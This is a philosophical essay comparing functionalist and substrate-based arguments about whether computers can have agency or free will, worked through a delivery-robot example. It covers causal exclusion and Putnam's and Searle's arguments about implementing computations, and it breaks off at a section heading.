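# Can computers have free will or agency? Functionalist and substrate-based arguments compared

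## What do "agency", "will" and "free will" mean when the question is about computers?

Agency is the capacity to act towards goals, as opposed to merely being moved. Free will is the capacity to choose among alternatives and control what one does. Philosophers developed both ideas with human beings in mind, and most of the argument about computers has concerned other things, such as whether they could be conscious and who is responsible for the harm they do. The philosopher Christian List remarks in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) that free will in machines has had surprisingly little attention. Those who do take up the question divide roughly into two camps. Functionalists hold that the right organisation of states and causes is enough for agency, whatever the machine is made of. Their opponents think that a digital computer lacks something an agent needs, but disagree about whether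 that is a living body, a certain kind of physics, consciousness, or goals that nobody else supplied.

A delivery robot, for example, might have a parcel to deliver and 15 per cent of its battery left. The short route climbs a hill and may drain the battery before the robot reaches the door. The long route is flat and passes a charging point, but the parcel will arrive late. The robot's software estimates the charge each route would use, scores both routes, and sends the motors the commands for the one with the better score. If the robot takes the long route, most onlookers would say that it chose to, and the dispute is over whether that is literally true.

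### Three questions about one robot

People who ask whether a computer can have free will often treat three questions as one, although answering yes to one doesn't settle the next. The first is whether a computer can act at all. The second is whether it can have a will, meaning that it can form its own intentions, keep them and carry them out. The third is whether that will can be free.

In a very broad sense, anything that brings about a change acts on something, so the hill acts on the robot's battery. Philosophers usually mean something much narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception, which owes its modern form to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, is that an agent is a being that can act intentionally, which normally means for reasons. The standard theory adds that a being can act intentionally just in case its beliefs, desires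 and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way. The words "in the right way" exclude cases like Davidson's climber, who intends to rid himself of the man hanging on his rope by letting go, and is so unnerved by this intention that his grip loosens. His intention caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose.

An intentional agent is a system that acts on states that work as beliefs and desires. List treats beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a target state, or rankings of such states. In the robot, the street map and the charge estimate might count as beliefs, and the stored target "parcel at the door" might count as a desire. Philosophers disagree about whether they do. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, while other philosophers accept beliefs wherever ascribing them best explains what a creature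 does.

Agency may also come in degrees. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe it as a profile of seven capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser extent: representation, goal-directedness, expectation (putting a value on each available behaviour), decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning from feedback, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these. A sponge larva, which swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor itself, has a limited profile, as does a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either has some claim to being an agent. The delivery robot, which compares whole routes before it moves, would rank higher than both on planning. But the scheme is functionalist, because it defines the seven capacities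 without reference to what a system is made of or whether it is alive. An opponent of functionalism therefore need not accept that a system with high levels of these capacities is an agent.

Having a will takes more than having beliefs and desires. Davidson at first held that an intention is simply a fitting pair of a belief and a desire. Most philosophers of action now disagree, largely because of Michael Bratman's work on planning in the 1980s. They hold that intentions have their own role in settling what to do, organising later plans and guiding movement once it starts. If the robot's software recomputes both scores ten times a second and turns the robot round whenever the balance tips, the robot has belief-like and desire-like states but nothing much like an intention. If the software instead decides on the flat route, schedules the charging stop and the remaining deliveries around that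 decision, and reconsiders only if a street is closed, the decision has at least the structure of an intention.

It is harder to say whether the intention is the robot's *own*. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in the structure of their will, because persons also have desires about their desires. A smoker, for example, may want not to want the next cigarette. A robot with no state that concerns its own targets has no such desires. On Frankfurt's view many agents lack them too, so his account describes a richer sort of will than the one at issue here. In the plainer sense, a system has a will if it has intentions that are its own and that it can carry out.

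A person can have a will that is not free. Someone who washes their hands for the twentieth time in an hour under a compulsion forms an intention and carries it out, but hardly anyone would call the choice free. List points to distinctions that courts draw between a premeditated crime and harm done while sleepwalking, or between a competent adult and one who acts under compulsion. His account of free will requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. It does not require powers such as overruling the laws of nature or controlling everything that shaped one's character. That seems right for a question about computers, because no human has such powers either, and a definition that required them would rule out computers for a reason that applies equally to humans.

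### Determinism and the views on free will

The best-known threat to free will is determinism, the thesis that a system's complete state at one time, together with its laws, fixes every later state. An ordinary program such as the robot's planner works this way, producing the same route whenever it has the same sensor readings and stored values. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist in a deterministic world. Libertarians (in a sense unrelated to the political movement) hold that free will exists and requires that determinism be false. Free-will sceptics hold that nobody has free will.

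*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports an online survey of academic philosophers from autumn 2020. On free will, 59.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8 per cent libertarianism and 11.2 per cent the view that there is no free will. The rest gave other answers, and a few respondents endorsed more than one view. Of the 7,685 philosophers in the target group, 1,785 (23 per cent) completed the survey, and the group included philosophers outside six English-speaking countries only if they published in English. Support for compatibilism seems to have lasted. The survey's results page, PhilPapers' *Free will*, compares similar departments in 2009 and 2020 and shows the compatibilist share rising from 59.1 to 62.8 per cent.

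The survey did not include a question about free will in machines, and the figure cannot be used to infer an answer. A compatibilist will not deny that the robot has free will merely because its program is deterministic, but may deny it for another reason, such as that the robot has no desires or is not alive. A libertarian can argue that no deterministic program has free will, because free will requires indeterminism. A sceptic denies that the robot has free will, but denies that its owner has it on the same grounds, so scepticism gives no reason to think that computers lack something people have.

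### Consciousness and responsibility are separate matters

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, in Thomas Nagel's phrase. On List's account, consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. One can describe without contradiction a system that selects and controls its actions but feels nothing, or a subject that has feelings but no control over its actions. Some researchers, including the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, think that consciousness and free will do belong together. They may be right, but their view needs an argument, and defining "agency" to include consciousness would hide that need.

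The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. In the 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers found that 3.4 per cent of those who answered the question accepted that some AI systems of the time were conscious, and 39.2 per cent accepted it for some future systems. Neither number measures how many philosophers think a machine could act or choose.

On List's account, moral responsibility requires both free will and the capacity for moral thinking. He finds it plausible that great apes choose and control what they do, though they largely lack the capacity for moral thinking. So one could hold that the delivery robot freely took the long route and still hold the company, rather than the robot, responsible for the late parcel. By contrast, Daniel Dennett, whose work on agency inspired List's, thought that the kinds of free will worth wanting are those that support responsibility.

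### Functionalism, by way of a mouse trap

Functionalists think that mental states are defined by their function, as mouse traps are. A mouse trap can be a wooden board with a sprung metal bar, or it can use glue, a box or poison. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's introduction to functionalism, all that matters in the end is that it can catch or kill mice. Similarly, if the function of memory is to store information for later use, then anything that has that function in a suitable system is a memory, whether or not the system is a brain.

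More exactly, functionalism as formulated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) is the view that what kind of mental state something is depends on its causal relations to sensory input, other mental states and behaviour. In a deliberately crude version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, and wincing or moaning. Functionalism differs from behaviourism, which tried to define each mental state by the behaviour it leads to, because it includes relations to other mental states. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam described these relations using a format from the theory of computation, a table of rules of the form "if the machine is in state S<sub>i</sub> and receives input I<sub>j</sub>, it goes into state S<sub>k</sub> and produces output O<sub>l</sub>".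 The effect of an input therefore depends on the state the machine is already in. In the same way, the robot's response to a low battery reading depends on its target. It goes by way of the charging point if the target is to finish the day's round, and up the hill if the target is to get this one parcel to the door no matter what.

If a causal role defines a mental state, then different physical states might play that role in different creatures. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might be one type of physical state in a human and another in a robot. A thing realises an abstract description when its physical states stand in the relations that the description specifies. For example, electrons moving through a pocket calculator's circuits realise an algorithm.

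Functionalism implies that if silicon circuits can play the whole role of a desire, then what plays that role in the robot is a desire, whatever else is true of silicon. It does not imply that every material can play the role, just as a mousetrap would not work with a spring made of butter. Critics can reject functionalism, or they can accept it and deny that a digital computer plays the role. A person can also be a functionalist about some mental states and not others. Bourget and Chalmers's survey asked part of its sample about theories of consciousness, and 33.0 per cent of those who answered accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness. The rest may still be functionalists about belief, desire and intention, which are the states that matter most for agency.

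### Three ways to oppose it

Substrate-based arguments hold that whether a system can have a will depends on its material or physics. An early example is the identity thesis of the 1950s, a rival of functionalism, which equates each type of mental state with a particular type of neural state. Taken at face value, the thesis means that no creature with a brain unlike ours could share our beliefs and desires, however similar its behaviour and inner organisation. Other such arguments concern physics more than tissue, such as the claim that a free choice needs physical events that no earlier state determines.

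Other opponents argue that agency requires living organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency describes a 2009 proposal by Barandiaran and colleagues that even a minimal agent must regulate its interactions with its surroundings and maintain itself by metabolism. A bacterium qualifies because its activity serves its own continued existence, even though it has no mental picture of any goal. Artificial systems do not qualify, or at least did not in 2009. This nearly reverses the ranking by Chai and Railton's capacities, since the bacterium is now an agent and the route-planning robot is not. The underlying idea is autopoiesis, a system's continuous production of its own parts and boundary, which does not in itself require carbon chemistry.

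A third group looks at where the goals came from. The company, not the robot, decided that parcels should reach doors and how heavily lateness should count. Chai and Railton, in the July 2026 update of their paper, observe that humans still specify most of the goals of AI systems, while the systems have some latitude over sub-goals and plans. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that, for this reason, we should see such machines as partners in a collaboration that humans initiate, supervise and manage. Chai and Railton add that the general idea of agency doesn't require goals to come from outside. This leaves open the possibility that future machines could have goals of their own, but it doesn't strengthen the case for agency in a machine whose goals all came from its maker.

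Changing the robot can remove one of these objections while leaving others in place. If its processor were replaced with living neurons that played exactly the same roles, the objection about material may no longer apply, but the goals would still be the company's. A silicon robot that continually rebuilt its own parts and boundary might satisfy those who require living organisation, but not those who think only neural tissue can have desires. A robot that developed its own aims over years on the street, and began neglecting its parcels to pursue them, would meet the objection about origins without being any more alive. Consciousness is a separate requirement that can be combined with any of these three.

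### What engineers mean by "agent"

Computer scientists use "agent" much more broadly. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which List quotes, describes artificial intelligence as "the study of agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions", a description that does not exclude a thermostat. But Chai and Railton note that in engineering, a program that recognises handwritten digits or predicts the structure of proteins does not usually count as an agent, because it takes no actions beyond its predictions.

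An AI agent of late 2026 is typically a language model (a program trained to continue text) combined with memory, tools and a control loop. The loop gives the model a task and a record of what has happened so far, then carries out whatever tool command the model produces, such as a web search, a piece of code or an instruction to a motor. It adds the result to the record and runs the model again until the task is finished or a limit is reached. If the delivery company had such a system control its robot, the robot would be an agent in the engineers' sense. A philosopher would still ask whether anything in the loop works as a belief, a desire or an intention.

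## If a computer is only hardware, software and function, does that rule out a will?

One common reason for denying that the delivery robot chooses its route is that nothing in it seems able to do the choosing. Its makers know every part, and none of the parts wants anything. In steps, the argument is:

1. A computer consists of hardware, software and function.
2. None of these is a will.
3. So a computer has no will.

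People reason similarly when they dismiss a chatbot as only a program that predicts text. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses "deflationism" for the view that no attribution of mentality to a language model is accurate or appropriate, and "inflationism" for the view that at least some are. In practice, most people in that dispute argue about one capacity at a time. For instance, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that language models do not understand meaning, though that is compatible with the models having goals. The argument about hardware, software and function would rule out more, because it applies to any computer, whatever program it runs.

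### The robot at three levels

The robot has 15 per cent of its battery left when it reaches the point where the two routes split. An electrical engineer could describe what happens next in terms of voltages. A sensor circuit registers the battery's voltage, many transistors switch, and current flows to the motors. A programmer could describe the same moment as program steps. The program reads the charge, estimates that getting to the charging point would use 17 per cent over the hill and 9 per cent on the flat road, compares the scores of the two routes, and calls the routine that steers left. A dispatcher watching on a map would say that the robot wants to deliver its parcel and believes the hill would drain its battery, so it is going the long way round.

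List distinguishes similar levels in computers generally, from electricity in microchips through logical operations and software to "beliefs" and "goals". He points out that software engineers can't do without the software level, even though everything at that level happens by means of electricity. He sees the same pattern in people. Neurons and electrochemical signals are the right level for some medical purposes, but to explain why someone votes or turns up for work, we need to mention what they believe and want. So a correct low-level description doesn't make a high-level one wrong.

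It doesn't make the high-level description correct either. It would be false to say that the hill wants to keep parcels away from its summit, however many levels of description a hill has. But the levels do show that hardware, software and function are not separate components like the robot's wheels, battery and lid. The software is a pattern that the hardware carries out, and "function" has to cover whatever else is true of what the robot does. If the robot has beliefs and goals, they have to come under "function", and whether they can depends on what that word means.

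### Three senses of "function"

In mathematics, a function is a mapping that assigns an output to each input. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, describes a Coke machine with a table like Putnam's. The table combines two mappings, one for what the machine dispenses and one for the state it enters next. A nickel moves the machine from its first state to its second. One could label the first state a desire for the full price and the second a desire for half of it, although Block adds that no functionalist would claim a Coke machine desires anything. The robot's planner also computes a mapping, from sensor readings and stored values to motor commands.

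Functionalists define mental states by their function, which usually means their causal role, or what they do within a larger system. In Block's example, anything that lifts the valves in a suitably organised engine is a valve-lifter, and a camshaft is one kind of device that does this.

A causal role is more than a mapping. Block points out that a system can satisfy a table of states and transitions even if none of its states causes any other, because something outside the system could cause every change. Suppose a clerk at the depot read the robot's sensors, looked up the next state in a printed table and set the robot's memory by radio. The robot would go through exactly the states the table lists, but those states would no longer cause one another without the clerk.

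"Function" can also mean a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces functionalism back to Aristotle, who held that the form of an axe is whatever enables it to cut. He thought the defining function of human beings is to survive and flourish as living, acting, perceiving and reasoning beings, and that no manufacturer had to assign it. The robot's purpose, by contrast, was chosen by the delivery company. Something can also keep its purpose when it can no longer play its role, as a robot with a flat battery is still for delivering parcels.

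The second premise is hard to deny if "function" means a mapping. A table that pairs sensor readings with motor commands is an abstract object, like a multiplication table, and doesn't want anything. The premise is nearly as plausible if "function" means an assigned purpose, because an axe is for cutting but has no wish to cut. But on either reading, the first premise leaves out how the states of the running machine cause one another, which is where a functionalist would look for a will.

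If "function" instead means a causal role, the first premise becomes plausible, because the inventory now includes everything the parts do to one another. But the second premise then means that no causal role could make a state a will, which functionalists deny. So the argument seems convincing only if "function" means a causal role in the first premise and a mapping or a purpose in the second. If the word has the same meaning in both premises, either the inventory is incomplete or the argument assumes the point in dispute.

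A defender could try to argue for the causal-role version of the second premise, perhaps starting from Block. He thinks functionalism's major weakness is that something could conceivably have the whole causal role of pain without being pain. This objection is less compelling for intentions. If a state settles which way the robot goes, organises the rest of its round and guides its wheels, a critic has to say what else it would need to be an intention.

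### From parts to wholes

The second premise might instead mean that none of the three items *has* a will. The argument would then be that a computer has no will because none of its parts has one. Inferring from parts to whole in this way is often a mistake, known as the fallacy of composition. According to van Eemeren and Grootendorst in *The fallacies of composition and division*, a property carries over from parts to whole only if it involves no comparison with a standard and doesn't depend on how the parts fit together. "Wooden" meets both conditions, so a chair whose parts are all wooden is itself wooden. "Cheap" involves a comparison, and a chair made from cheap parts may be expensive, as a chair by the designer Gerrit Rietveld can be. "Poisonous" depends on how the parts fit together, since sodium and chlorine are both deadly but combine to make table salt.

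Van Eemeren and Grootendorst count machines, along with novels and soccer teams, as wholes whose structure matters. Palomar College's logic teaching page, *Distributive Fallacy*, gives the example of a carburettor in perfect working order that may still not do its job in the wrong car. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst also give an example that comes close to a will, in which a cabinet is irresolute even though every minister is resolute, because the ministers want different things.

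Almost everyone would agree that having a will depends on structure. Even someone who thinks that only neurons can support a will does not think that every arrangement of neurons would have one. So the fact that no transistor or line of code has a will doesn't show that the robot has none. The robot may still lack a will, but showing that requires a different argument.

Dennett's parity argument exposes the mistake by applying the same reasoning to people. List quotes a passage from *Freedom Evolves* (2003) in which Dennett describes a person as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a "mindless mechanism", with no extra ingredient. In an interview with Big Think, Dennett extended the description to the motor proteins inside each neuron and said that people are robots made of robots made of robots. If the argument about computers were valid, it would also be valid to argue that no person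 has a will, because a person consists of cells and their activities, and none of these has a will. Most people would reject that conclusion. Anyone who rejects it but accepts the conclusion about computers needs to identify a relevant difference between people and computers.

We can generally explain how a whole does what none of its parts can. Block mentions a refrigerator factory, whose output we explain by what each assembly line, worker and machine can do and how they are organised. Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, recalls proposing in 1978 that we explain intelligence the same way. We divide an intelligent system into simpler subsystems, such as evaluators and rememberers, and keep dividing those until only units that add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers remain. We can easily divide the robot's planner in this way.

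But many systems that can be divided into hardware, software and function have no will, including the Coke machine. The parity argument gives no reason to think the robot is different. List therefore concludes only that an AI system's mechanical make-up does not by itself rule out free will.

### What might a computer's inventory lack?

The defender's best reply is that the two inventories are not alike. A person may have something that a list of cells and their activities omits or fails to bring out, and that no list of a computer's parts and operations would include. Hertzmann's *We Aren’t Just Computers* argues for a similar caution in general terms. He says computation is a very useful model of the brain, but that doesn't make the brain a computer in every respect. People also resemble steam engines in needing fuel whose energy we can measure in calories, and nobody infers that they are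 just engines. He adds that no one knows scientifically what makes someone a person and not merely a machine.

That is a fair objection to the claim that the parity argument proves computers can have wills. It doesn't support the conclusion that they can't. Anyone defending that conclusion has to name what the delivery robot lacks, and if nobody knows what the difference is, nobody can show that the robot has no will.

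Some would say that a person also has a soul. That would block the parity argument, since a person would no longer consist only of cells and their activities. It wouldn't refute functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as officially neutral between materialism and dualism, because a non-physical state could also play a causal role. A response to Dennett in First Things' *The Human Brain is a Machine* objects that robots, as the writer understands it, don't have free will. If lacking free will is part of what "robot" means, Dennett was wrong to call people robots, but we also can't call the delivery machine a robot until we know whether it has free will.

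Life is a more promising candidate. Fitch (2008), in *Nano-intentionality*, argues that cells such as neurons have a goal-directedness of their own. A cell can rearrange its own material structure in response to damage or the distribution of nutrients. Fitch says that no existing computer or component has this capacity, and he thinks it is a necessary building block for minds. The blog Conscious Entities (2008) replied that at least half of what neurons contribute to a mind seems to come from how they process information, which a computer might be able to copy, and that a computer might also simulate the molecules of an amoeba. Fitch does identify a difference between brains and present computers, but the fact that human minds depend on cells with this capacity doesn't show that every mind must.

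Dennett came to think that he had made neurons sound too much like computer components. Engineers, he wrote in 2008, keep a component's needs almost entirely separate from its performance. Every circuit gets enough power, and a scheduler shares out processing time, so no part risks going without. Neurons, he now believed, compete for energy, raw materials and influence in their networks, whereas a computer "doesn't have to care". The robot can run out of charge, but in an ordinary design its circuits don't compete for what remains. Each draws the power it needs until the whole machine shuts down.

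Dennett thought silicon no less suitable for caring than organic molecules, so he did not attribute this difference to the material. An engineer might therefore be able to build a computer to which the objection didn't apply. Dennett also continued to call neurons robots. *Cognition all the way down* (Levin and Dennett, 2020) later urged biologists to understand cells as "agents with agendas (even if unthinking ones)". This weakens the picture of a person as a heap of mindless parts, but the parity argument requires only that no cell has a *will*, and an unthinking agenda is much less than a will. For someone who still thinks life is what is missing, the question is whether an agent has to be alive, and in particular whether life can be separated from its material as software can from hardware.

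Another candidate is experience. A courier experiences the climb up the hill and the worry about being late, while the robot may experience nothing. Block's concern about pain has most force here, because it is easier to imagine a causal role being filled without a feeling than without an intention. But a will might not need feelings, so the question is whether it requires consciousness.

The third candidate is goals that nobody else supplied. According to *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* (2006), one of the most influential arguments against thinking computers is that a computer's intentionality, meaning the capacity of its states to be about things, is derived from its programmer, while ours is intrinsic. Dennett accepted that the computer's intentionality is derived but argued that ours is too. On this view, the robot differs less sharply from people than it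 seems to, even though the company helped give it its goals. The worry about derived intentionality goes back to Ada Lovelace's remarks in the 1840s on Charles Babbage's planned computer, and it raises the question of whether a goal that people built in can be the machine's own.

### Who would have the will?

If the robot did have a will, it would be odd to say that the processor had it, just as it seems odd to List that a smartphone could acquire free will by running the right app. He answers that free will would belong to the AI system as a whole, meaning the choice-making agent that the computer implements when it runs the software, rather than to the device. He compares this to humans, where the person has free will and the brain is part of the hardware that implements the person.

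On this account, the second premise is true of the hardware and seems true of the stored program as well. The robot's processor could run a ticket machine instead, and a copy of the planner on a memory stick doesn't choose anything. The argument still fails, because it covers the device and the program separately but leaves out the system that exists when the device runs the program.

List thinks companies can also be agents, with people and their relations as their "hardware" instead of circuits. The delivery company might therefore be an agent, with goals that are not simply those of any one employee. This makes it harder to say where one agent ends and another begins. If fifty robots each run their own copy of the planner, it seems natural to count fifty systems, because each has its own map position, charge estimate and plan. If one server plans for the whole fleet, a single system with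 fifty bodies is the better candidate. Either way, saying that the system chose the flat road assumes that its beliefs and goals, and not just its circuits, made a difference to where the wheels went.

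## Does software cause anything, or does the hardware do all the work?

The electrical engineer describes the robot's turn on to the flat road in terms of voltages and currents, without mentioning a decision. The voltages would have had the same effect if nobody had ever described them as a low-battery reading or a goal. On this view, the robot's "beliefs" and "goals" are like subtitles, which accompany the action on screen but don't affect it.

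### If the voltages are enough, what is left for the decision to do?

Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into an argument about human minds, which philosophers call the causal exclusion argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, it is the leading objection to the view that mental states cause behaviour even though they are distinct from physical states. Applied to the robot, it goes like this:

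1. The exact pattern of voltages in the controller is sufficient to cause the turn.
2. The robot's low-battery state is distinct from that pattern, because other patterns could realise it. But it supervenes on the voltages, meaning that it can't change unless they do.
3. If a property is sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect.
4. So the low-battery state doesn't cause the turn.

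Functionalists can't easily give up the second premise, since it follows from multiple realisability. They usually attack the third, which is Kim's exclusion principle. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), List and Menzies do so using Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at all red things and nothing else. The pigeon is shown a crimson target and pecks. The target's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, but it would be misleading to call that the cause, rather than its being red, because the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet target too.

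List and Menzies conclude that being sufficient for an effect is not the same as causing it. On their account, a cause makes a difference to its effect. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if two conditionals are true:

- If F were present, G would be present.
- If F were absent, G would be absent.

Both conditionals concern a range of situations relevantly similar to the actual one, and not just what happened this time.

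To apply this to the robot, suppose its planner chooses the hill whenever the robot has enough charge. The charge is "low" when the stored estimate covers the 9 per cent needed for the flat road but not the 17 per cent needed for the hill. The estimate is now 15 per cent. The controller stores this number in a row of memory cells. In each cell, any voltage within a certain band counts as a 1, so a great many exact voltage patterns would store the same number. V is the pattern actually present.

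The low-battery state passes both tests. If the robot were in that state, whether at 12, 15 or 16 per cent, it would take the flat road. If it had 40 per cent, it would climb the hill. V passes only the first test. If V were present, the robot would take the flat road, but it isn't true that without V it would have gone over the hill. In the most similar situations without V, one cell is a few millivolts higher, the stored number is still 15, and the robot still takes the flat road. So the low-battery state, not V, made the difference to the turn, even though V was sufficient for it.

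List and Menzies call this "downwards exclusion", because a higher-level cause excludes a lower-level one. It occurs when the effect would survive small changes in how the cause is realised. The reverse can also happen. If a loose connection made the robot turn left only at one exact voltage, the voltage would be the cause and the low-battery state would not. Whether exclusion occurs, and in which direction, therefore depends on the system. Engineers design digital circuits so that small voltage variations do not affect the result, which makes the robot an especially clear case of higher-level states making the difference.

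The evidence from brains is more complicated, but it supports the same conclusion. List and Menzies use James Woodward's example of recordings that Richard Andersen's group at Caltech made from single neurons in monkeys. The group's program used firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 12.5 per cent for guessing. Very different sequences of firing can produce the same rate. If one sequence had not occurred, another that realised the same intention probably would have, and the monkey would still have reached for the same target.

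Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, objects that too many things qualify as causes under the two conditionals. Suppose the pigeon's trainers have only a crimson disc and a blue one. If the disc hadn't been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon wouldn't have pecked, so being crimson now satisfies both conditionals. Similarly, V would satisfy both if the robot had a crude sensor that could produce only two exact voltage patterns, one for "low" and one for "full". Jäger also complains that List and Menzies don't explain which other situations count as most similar to the actual one.

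His remedy is to ask whether the effect required all the detail in the proposed cause. If the robot had been in its low-battery state without V, it would still have turned, so V contains more detail than the turn required. Unlike List and Menzies, Jäger keeps a version of the exclusion principle, but he thinks the high-level state can exclude the low-level one. The low-battery state therefore remains a cause on both accounts.

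Kim would not have accepted either of them. He said he used "causation" to mean production, in which one thing brings about another, and that this is stronger than one thing depending on another. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what production is. If it only means being reliably sufficient, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill produces his failure to become pregnant.

That is a fair complaint, though it doesn't prove that there is no such thing as production, and one may still feel that the voltages push current into the motor while the low-battery state pushes nothing. But this would be an odd reason to deny a will to computers in particular, because Kim's argument was about brains, so human decisions would push nothing either. A voltage is also a large-scale property that many arrangements of electrons can realise, so the exclusion principle threatens to rule out voltages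 as causes too. Difference-making also seems more relevant to whether the robot *controls* where it goes, since controlling something involves being able to make it go one way rather than another.

List also explains control using "control variables", which are parameters we can change to produce systematic changes in something else. He quotes John Campbell's claim that psychological states are control variables for human actions and that there are none at the physical level. An engineer who wanted the robot to avoid the hill more often would raise the charge reserve the planner requires, and the robot's routes would change predictably. Altering the voltage of a memory cell, without knowing which number it helped to store, would be a poor way to control the robot's route. Still, the engineer could stop the robot by cutting power to its motors, so Campbell's claim about the physical level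 seems too strong for robots.

This answers Kim's objection, but it doesn't take much to be a difference-making cause. A thermostat's setting makes a difference to whether the heating comes on, and hardly anyone thinks a thermostat has a will. The low-battery state can likewise be a real cause without being a belief.

### Could a rock run the robot's program?

The reply to Kim assumes that the robot really is running its planner. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle denied that physics alone could make this true. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but it has to produce a certain physical effect, so not every material will work. Searle argued that something is a computer only because someone can treat its states as 0s and 1s, and that one can treat anything that way. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern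 in the movements of its molecules had the same structure. If every large wall is running the robot's planner, then running the planner can't be what makes something an agent.

Hilary Putnam, whose machine tables had helped to launch functionalism, had already published a more detailed argument of this kind in 1988. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets it out roughly as follows:

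1. Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice.
2. Group its total states by the minute, and call the groups s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>7</sub>.
3. Choose a program. A simple one alternates between two states, so that in seven steps it goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.
4. Say that the rock is in state *a* whenever it is in s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>3</sub>, s<sub>5</sub> or s<sub>7</sub>, and in state *b* whenever it is in s<sub>2</sub>, s<sub>4</sub> or s<sub>6</sub>.
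5. The rock then goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, which matches the program step for step.

The same method works for a program with any number of states, because we can assign each of the rock's minutes to whichever state we need.

Putnam's simple program takes no input, whereas the robot's does. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) shows how to handle input, using a machine that Alan Turing described in 1950. It is a wheel that turns 120 degrees every second, cycling through positions 1, 2 and 3 unless a brake holds it still. The brake is the machine's input, so the wheel's next position depends on whether it is on. But if we know that the brake will stay off, we know that the next six positions will be 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A counter like a car's milometer can match that sequence if we label counts 1 and 4 "position 1", counts 2 and 5 "position 2", and counts 3 and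 6 "position 3". A rock, which also never repeats a state, could replace the counter.

The robot's planner is more complicated than a wheel, but if we fix its sensor readings in advance, it too will go through a single sequence of states. We could then label a rock's states so that the rock goes through the same sequence and "chooses" the flat road.

### What it takes to run a program

Chalmers replies that the rock matches only a record of one run. To implement a program, a system must also be able to handle cases that didn't arise in that run. For every transition in the program's table, if the system were in the corresponding physical state and received the corresponding input, it would have to enter the right next state, no matter how it had reached the first state.

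The rock fails even for the transitions it did make, because a lorry passing at 12:03 might have put it into a state with no label. Putnam argued that the rock's state in one minute determines its state in the next, but he could show this only by including the conditions around the rock during that next minute, which Chalmers considers illegitimate. The rock also fails for transitions it didn't make. The robot would have climbed the hill at 40 per cent charge, and nothing about the rock corresponds to that.

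This reply to Putnam is only partly successful, as Chalmers himself shows by repairing Putnam's argument. An object does implement every program that takes no input if it contains a reliable clock and a "dial", meaning any part that stays in whatever state it is put in, as a mark on a rock does. Chalmers concludes that programs without input have too little structure to describe a mind, since they can only go through one fixed sequence of states. But adding input doesn't entirely solve the problem. With a dial and a record of its inputs, a machine that always prints 0 could count as implementing a program that tests for prime numbers and then prints 0 regardless of the result.

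Chalmers therefore requires the parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the machine, which can vary independently. In the robot, the charge estimate, the map position and the target are stored in different places in memory, and changing one alone has a definite effect on what happens next. A false implementation could meet this requirement only if every part recorded the previous state of every other part. With three parts, the system would triple in size at each step, and after a hundred steps it would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original size. False implementations are therefore logically possible but, as far as we can tell, physically impossible. Chalmers admits that he still has no principled way to exclude the logical possibility, and that ordinary computers with virtual memory, which move data from place to place, don't fit his definition neatly.

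The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* suggests another reply. By Putnam's method, the list 1, 2, 3 and so on would also implement every program, because we could assign each step of the program to a number. Such a mapping merely lists the steps of the computation. To use the rock as a route planner, we would have to work out the route before we could label the rock's states.

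Searle conceded that a tighter definition of computation that included causal relations between program states could probably rule out the claim that walls run WordStar. He thought the deeper problem would remain, which is that whether a physical state counts as a symbol depends on an observer. Bishop (2009), in *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain*, illustrates this with a logic gate that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. The gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true", but OR if 0 volts means "true".

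The example shows that the physics of a gate doesn't determine what we should call it. But relabelling the gates in the robot's controller wouldn't send the robot over the hill. Whichever labels we use, the same charge readings lead to the same wheel movements through the same causal steps, and a functionalist about agency is interested in those steps. Bishop also imagines connecting a chess program to a strip of coloured lights, so that the same computation is a game in one setting and an art exhibit in another. That is a good reason not to infer a system's goals from its code alone. But the number 15 affects where the robot goes because the controller is connected to a battery and wheels, not because of the labels an observer chooses.

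In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir raises the related difficulty that one physical system may implement several automata at once. If each were sufficient for a different mind, the system would have several minds. Chalmers accepts this consequence and compares it to a computer running two programs.

### Bishop's reply, and why it matters less for agency

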